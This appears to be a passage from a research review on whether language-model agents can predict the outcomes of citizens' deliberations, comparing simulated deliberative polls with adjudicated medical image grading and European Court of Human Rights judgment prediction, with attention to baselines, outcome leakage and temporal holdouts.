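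The mismatch could explain some failures better than others. DeepSeek's rigidity might be realistic, since people who only read a briefing may barely change their opinion of the other party. GPT-5.1's reversal is harder to explain this way, though reading opponents' arguments without meeting anyone might leave people slightly more irritated. Overshoot is the hardest to explain, because the agents moved further than the participants despite receiving less.

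When Wali and Tayyab added comments from other agents to the prompt, GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, which fits the idea that part of its reversal came from the missing discussion. But Gemini's overshoot nearly tripled. When they instead replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, both models shifted by −0.75. More than half of Gemini's apparent softening therefore occurred without any political information, and GPT-5.1 came closer to the participants after reading the unrelated articles than after reading the briefing. Simulated deliberation needs this kind of control for the same reason that a deliberative poll needs a control group.

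The models' shifts also depended on the wording of the questions. The survey questions referred to "those people" without naming them. When the prompt named the other party instead, Gemini's shift shrank from −1.36 to −0.34 and GPT-5.1's from +0.50 to +0.24. This version left out independents, which may explain some of the difference.

### Do simulated groups reason like real ones?

Even a simulation that gets the verdict wrong might reproduce something of how deliberation works. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, looks for this with the *Deliberative Reason Index*, a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue, called considerations, and rank several policies. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate and how strongly their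 policy rankings correlate. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs)

Suppose two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings at 0.5. The pair scores 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4. They agree more about the considerations than about the policies, which suggests that at least one of them has not connected the two. The index measures how closely a pair's agreement on policies matches their agreement on considerations, so two opponents whose correlations are both −0.6 score a perfect 1. Flechtner gives the index's range as −1 to 1, but a pair with correlations of 0.8 and −0.5 would score −1.6.

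The study covers 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and uses survey answers from 407 human participants for comparison. Groups of five agents discussed each topic for two rounds. Flechtner used 11 configurations of models, including two that mixed models from different companies, and three sets of instructions: no discussion, a brief request to deliberate, and a longer prompt that asked the agents to consider each other's views and avoid premature consensus. Flechtner ran each combination of topic, configuration and instructions five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

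Real assemblies raised the index by 0.099 on average. Agents with the longer prompt raised it by 0.029 more than agents that had no discussion, but the confidence interval for this gain just includes zero when it accounts for differences between topics. The gain was largest, at about 0.24, on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on a begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden. With only 12 topics, this is at most weak evidence that simulations work better on practical questions than on moral ones. If they do, they would be less useful for a benchmark about values.

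Flechtner showed the agents their earlier answers and asked them to update them. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, reminding agents of their starting positions sharply reduced how much they changed their views, so Flechtner's prompt may explain some of the shortfall.

The agents were also too much alike from the start. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' standardized survey answers, which was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. Mixing models from different companies raised the agents' average only to about 9.5. During deliberation, the people moved closer together by 1.2 on average, while the agents moved slightly apart.

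Personas can supply the missing diversity. In a pilot with 60 simulated deliberations on three of the topics, Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters by their opinions before deliberation and wrote a persona for each cluster. This raised the agents' initial diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. People in the real assemblies had come to agree more about the considerations and especially about the policies. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, which are what a verdict records.

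The way the pilot allotted seats may partly explain this. On one topic, energy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, and one agent represented each cluster, so one person's views had as much weight as those of 14 others. Giving each cluster one agent is a reasonable way to test whether agents can handle disagreement, but a poor way to predict what the 29 people would conclude.

Even a high index would not guarantee a correct verdict, since a group can reason consistently toward either side. In the study, the agents averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of discussion quality, almost the same as the 2.98 for participants in Europolis, a European deliberative poll. Together with the Shin-Kori transcripts, this result is good evidence that a team cannot tell from the quality of a simulated discussion whether its outcome is right.

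### Agents trained on real discussions

None of these studies trained its agents on the outcomes of deliberation, and prompting alone may not make a model's opinions shift the way people's do. The closest test of trained agents is *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which collected conversations among 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, held short text chats with each of the other three members in turn, and then gave a final private opinion. A session took 25 to 30 minutes.

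The researchers trained three small language models to predict what a participant would write next. They then had agents replay whole discussions, giving each agent a participant's demographic details, first opinion and first public message. In one version of the test, they withheld 32 topics from training. The table shows the average error in predicting how far a participant's private opinion would move on these topics.

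| Model | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.79 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.43 | 1.25 |

Training improved all three models. Llama's error was only slightly larger on new topics than on familiar ones with new participants (0.99 against 0.90), which is encouraging for a team that wants to label new items. Training also corrected much of the agents' tendency to agree too readily. The spread of private opinion on these topics shrank by 0.08 points in the human groups, compared with 0.47 among Llama's agents before training and 0.12 afterward.

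An average error of about one point on a six-point scale is still large. The no-change baseline's error would equal the average distance people moved, so the baseline would beat the trained Llama if that distance was under a point, which seems quite possible. Chuang and colleagues also fitted a simple formula in which each person moves a fixed fraction of the way toward a partner's view in every round. The best fraction for private opinions on the training topics was about 7%, which leaves roughly 80% of the weight on a person's original opinion after three rounds.

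The conversations also differed greatly from a deliberative poll. Participants received no briefing, could not question experts and talked with each partner for only a few minutes, so these records, like those of the Habermas Machine, contain little about how people respond to new information. Like DeepMind's reward model, the agents needed a real person's opinion on every topic.

No published study appears to have trained agents on some deliberative polls and tested them on others. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* describes a related project that models agents on the ways of reasoning observed in real citizens' assemblies, but the abstract gives no results. The 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues chose for DeliberationBench have known opinion shifts and could be used to train agents for such a study, but they are very little data for fine-tuning.

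Some of the prompted models are also out of date. Wali and Tayyab ran theirs in December 2025 and January 2026, and stronger versions have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Jang and colleagues used newer models between August and October 2026, but these did no better. The model closest to the real panel after discussion was GPT-4.1-mini, one of the oldest in their study. However, Jang and colleagues chose mostly small, cheap models and, like Wali and Tayyab, turned off the step-by-step reasoning that current models can do before answering. A leading model with reasoning switched on might do better.

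A poll held in October 2025 could test such a model without leakage, provided the model's training data ends before then. In the poll, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado deliberated on Colorado's law regulating AI systems that make decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the organizers compared the results with those of control groups. For newer models, a team would have to run its simulation and publish the predictions before the next poll takes place.

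## Expert panels and courts as longer-running tests

Researchers in medicine and law have tried this kind of extrapolation on far more items than anyone has put to a citizens' panel. In medical imaging, specialists discuss a small set of scans until they agree, and engineers use the agreed grades to tune and test models trained on quick grades. The results are fairly encouraging, although the models depend heavily on the quick grades. In law, researchers train models on past court decisions and use them to predict others. Those results are mostly a warning, because high scores have often come from flawed tests.

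### Discussing scans until everyone agrees

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-point scale (none, mild, moderate, severe, proliferative), and they often disagree. *Adjudication* is one way to settle such disagreements. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded each image separately, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade.

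The training set had 1,665,151 images, too many to adjudicate, so the researchers trained the model on grades already given by a screening network or individual ophthalmologists. The specialists adjudicated only 3,737 other images, about one for every 450 in the training set, plus 1,958 for the final test. The researchers used the 3,737 to choose settings such as image resolution and network design, not to train the model. A similar approach for a benchmark team would be to train a model on quick survey answers and use its deliberated subset to choose between versions.

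Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 of the 1,813 test images that were clear enough to grade, or 6%. The new grade was more severe in 97 of them. A specialist also reviewed 193 images on which the panel's grade differed from the majority grade of three general ophthalmologists. The most common reason, with 69 cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 39 cases, the two groups differed on whether a spot was disease or an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and in 30 on whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage.

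The table compares several ways of predicting whether the panel would find moderate or worse disease, which it did in 210 images.

| Predictor | Cases found, of 210 | False alarms | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every image negative | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Model | 204 | 123 | 93% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 176 | 31 | 96% |
| Majority of the three specialists before discussion | 185 | 10 | 98% |

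Krause and colleagues set the model to catch nearly all disease, which suits a screening program but makes it somewhat less accurate. On the full five-point scale, the model agreed with the panel about as well as an individual ophthalmologist did. The last row is the no-change baseline, which is very hard to beat because the majority of three separate expert opinions almost always matched the label that discussion produced. The discussions mattered mainly for the 25 cases of disease that the majority had missed.

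In the low-resolution images that an earlier model used, a microaneurysm might fill a single pixel. Higher resolution barely improved the detection of mild or worse disease when the researchers scored models against majority votes, but it raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they scored them against adjudicated grades. This is probably because majority votes had marked many images with microaneurysms as healthy, so a model lost credit for finding them. A team that tuned its model on quick survey answers could likewise reject the version that best predicts deliberation. The final model also had more training data and a newer network than its predecessor, so it's unclear from the study how much of its accuracy came from the adjudicated set.

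The study also doesn't measure the repeatability ceiling, because only one panel adjudicated each image. Some disagreements between panels would come from different grading rules rather than different readings of the image. For diabetic macular edema, a related condition, the tuning and test sets used different definitions of how close a deposit had to be to the center of the retina. Two citizens' panels could disagree for a similar reason if they interpreted "reduce the number of refugees" differently.

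### What recent medical studies keep

Recent studies mostly use adjudication to make an answer key for testing a model, not to label further items. Their value to a benchmark team depends on what they record. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians deliberated on 110 images until they were unanimous, but the study did not keep their individual ratings. Without those ratings, we can't tell how often discussion changed an answer or calculate a baseline that assumes it never did. *Large language models for pneumonia detection in radiology reports via text analysis* has a more useful design. Different experts read each report in two separate rounds and met to discuss only the reports on which the rounds disagreed, so quick labels can be compared with considered ones.

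Labels described as "adjudicated" do not always come from a discussion. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of retinopathy screening in Liberia, one senior specialist settled disagreements between two optometrists. Such labels record an expert's judgment on a closer look rather than what a group would conclude together.

 

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested an algorithm in a nationwide program and accepted a severity grade without adjudication if the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on it. This saves specialists a lot of time, but any error the two share stays in the answer key and is scored as correct for both. A benchmark team would have the same problem if it deliberated only on items where its model and a quick survey disagreed.

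### Predicting the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Seven judges hear a typical case. The court publishes its judgments with reasons, so its archive is a large collection of considered verdicts by small groups. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), interest in predicting these verdicts grew after a 2016 study reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases, but similar methods did worse on larger datasets.

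In *Using machine learning to predict decisions*, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling note that the 2016 model's input included the court's legal reasoning, which sometimes includes the verdict. They removed that part and kept the procedure and the facts. Their method counts words and short phrases, gives more weight to those that appear in few cases, and searches for the combination that best separates violations from non-violations. With random splits, its predictions were correct 75% of the time on average across nine articles of the Convention.

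They then trained the model on older cases and tested it on later ones, using the three articles with the most data. The first row of the table uses a random split with the same amount of training data as the next two rows.

| Test cases | Article 3 (torture) | Article 6 (fair trial) | Article 8 (private life) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all years | 78% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| 2014–15, trained on cases up to 2013 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
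| 2016–17, trained on cases up to 2013 | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| 2016–17, trained on cases up to 2005 | 69% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

The drop from 76% to 68% is probably real. The further drop to 66% could easily be chance, because each of these averages comes from fewer than 300 cases. The last row combines a ten-year gap with a training set less than half the size, so age alone may not explain the result. The sharp fall for Article 8 is still plausible, since the article covers private correspondence, which has changed a great deal. But that result comes from only 56 cases and is no different from guessing.

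Even 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Chen (2018), commenting on an early version of the study, pointed out that the court finds a violation in about 80% of these decisions, so always answering "violation" would be right more often than the model. The researchers tested on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, where that rule scores only 50%, so the model had learned something. But it may not have learned enough to change a label. Suppose that it is right 75% of the time on both kinds of case and that 80% of cases are violations. When it predicts no violation, the probability of a violation is still

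0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 57%

The best label is therefore "violation" whatever the model predicts. The prediction is useful only for estimating the probability of a violation, which falls from 80% to 57%. Predicted verdicts would have the same weakness on a benchmark where most items are lopsided. Chen makes a similar point about a model that predicts US Supreme Court decisions. Its accuracy was about 70%, roughly the share of decisions the court reverses, and it did poorly on close cases.

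In another experiment, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave the model only the judges' surnames, and it still predicted 65% of outcomes correctly. So the outcome may depend on who hears the case, as it can depend on who sits at a table in a deliberative poll. But a judge from the accused state always takes part, so the surnames also reveal which country is on trial.

### Case texts that give away the outcome

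Removing the legal reasoning from a judgment does not make it a fair test, because the judges also write the summary of the facts. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that courts decide which disputed facts to accept and record those that matter for the ruling. A lawyer predicting the outcome of a pending case has no such summary. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 prediction papers and found that only 12 used data available before the decision.

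The European court sends some complaints to the accused government with a summary and questions, often years before it rules, and publishes these documents. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues had three models predict the outcomes of the same cases twice, once from the early summaries and once from the facts in the final judgments. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

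| Year of judgment | Always answer "violation" | Facts from the judgment | Earlier summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 78–87% | 66–68% |
| 2019 | 58% | 79–92% | 61–67% |
| 2020 | 67% | 56–62% | 60–65% |

For 2019, the accuracy of the best model on the judgments fell from 92% to 65% when it had only the earlier summaries. In 2018 and 2019, the two neural language models beat simple word counts on the judgments but not on the summaries, which suggests that much of their advantage came from picking up traces of the outcome. Predictions from the summaries were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the constant answer in those two years, but less accurate in 2020. The researchers could not explain why accuracy on the judgments fell sharply in 2020.

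Leakage may explain only part of the gap, because the early summary gives only the applicant's side and so gave the models less information. Text length doesn't seem to matter, since shortening the facts from the judgments left the word-counting model about as accurate.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) searched 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims for wording that revealed the outcome. The models were given short summaries written by another language model, which had been told to leave out the outcome. Experts still found signs of the outcome in 289 of 1,128 test claims. The researchers then had a language model pick out 200 revealing three-word phrases, such as "respondents failed to." A classifier given only those phrases, 4% of the total, outperformed law PhD students who had read the full summaries.

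Retraining without the 200 phrases hardly lowered the score. Watson and colleagues conclude that the texts contain real predictive information as well as shortcuts. That may be right, but the remaining text could contain shortcuts that the search missed. Two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases. One agreed with the language model on only 67% of them and the other on only 53%, and the experts agreed with each other on 73%.

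A benchmark team could make this mistake when describing its own items. If someone writes the background to a proposal after a panel has discussed it, the text may emphasize the arguments that prevailed. The model should be given only what participants received beforehand. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule, leaving out every document filed on or after the day a case ended and testing only on later cases.

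### Decisions made after a model's training

A language model may also reproduce a published ruling from its training data instead of predicting it. No published study appears to have tested current models on court cases decided after their training ended, but there are results from related tasks. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested how well four models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed or stopped. On trials whose outcome became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, that model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 and Claude's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Gemini and DeepSeek scored within the margin of error of chance.

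Memory is one explanation, but the later trials may also have been harder to predict. Claude's cutoff was later than GPT-5.5's, and on the 43 trials that ended after Claude's cutoff, its score recovered to 0.82. Only nine of those trials had stopped, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.94.

A model's knowledge can also become wrong when the world changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws that were amended after the models were trained. Without access to the new text, ChatGPT-5.1 got about 40% of outcomes right, though guessing would often score 50%, and none of its legal reasoning was correct. The models rarely expressed doubt. A model could be just as confident in an outdated answer about a panel's verdict on a policy that has since changed.

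Contested cases are hard to predict even without a time gap. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models, all now old, on US cases that had split the judges. The models matched the court 46% to 54% of the time and agreed with one another more than with the court. Newer models may do better on such cases, but a high score on easy cases would not show that they do.

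### What carries over to value questions

A biopsy can show that a whole expert panel got a diagnosis wrong, whereas a citizens' panel can only be checked against another panel. But medical AI studies often don't check their labels against external evidence like a biopsy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of 44 dental studies, found that 33 took an expert's reading of the same image as the truth. None of the studies in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* checked its labels against clinical outcomes. Scores in such studies measure agreement with experts, much as a benchmark of deliberated verdicts measures agreement with panels.

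Expert verdicts are still easier to predict because the underlying fact gives specialists something to converge on and can give their first mistakes a consistent direction. Quick graders miss small lesions, so discussion usually makes the grade more severe, and a model can learn this pattern. Deliberation on policy has no usual direction. In America in One Room, for example, opinions on the minimum wage and the trade agreement shifted in opposite directions. Specialists also have to settle on one grade, while a citizens' panel may stay divided.

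Courts follow precedent. Judges are expected to decide similar cases alike, so an earlier ruling gives them a reason to rule the same way and also helps predict their decision. A panel discussing the minimum wage has no duty to be consistent with one that discussed refugees, and its members have probably never heard of that panel. A model trained on panels' verdicts can rely only on regularities in what people value and which arguments persuade them. If models predict the rulings of courts, which try to be consistent, with only 60% to 68% accuracy, a team should not expect high accuracy when predicting a panel's verdict from the text of an item alone.

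However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to benchmarks. The court dismisses most complaints early (37,289 in 2020), so the remaining cases are often harder than a typical survey question. They can also depend on disputed facts that the early summary does not settle, while a benchmark item is complete as written. A benchmark team can also survey people on every item first, and courts have no equivalent. The retinopathy study is therefore the better model, with quick human answers on every item and considered ones on a small sample.

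The decline in accuracy over time is the legal result most likely to carry over, because public values also change and precedent doesn't constrain them. A team that keeps adding items should therefore keep adding deliberations and report accuracy separately for each year. It could follow the example of *JURI SAYS*, in which Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues present a public website that forecasts pending judgments of the European court and shows each forecast beside the eventual decision.
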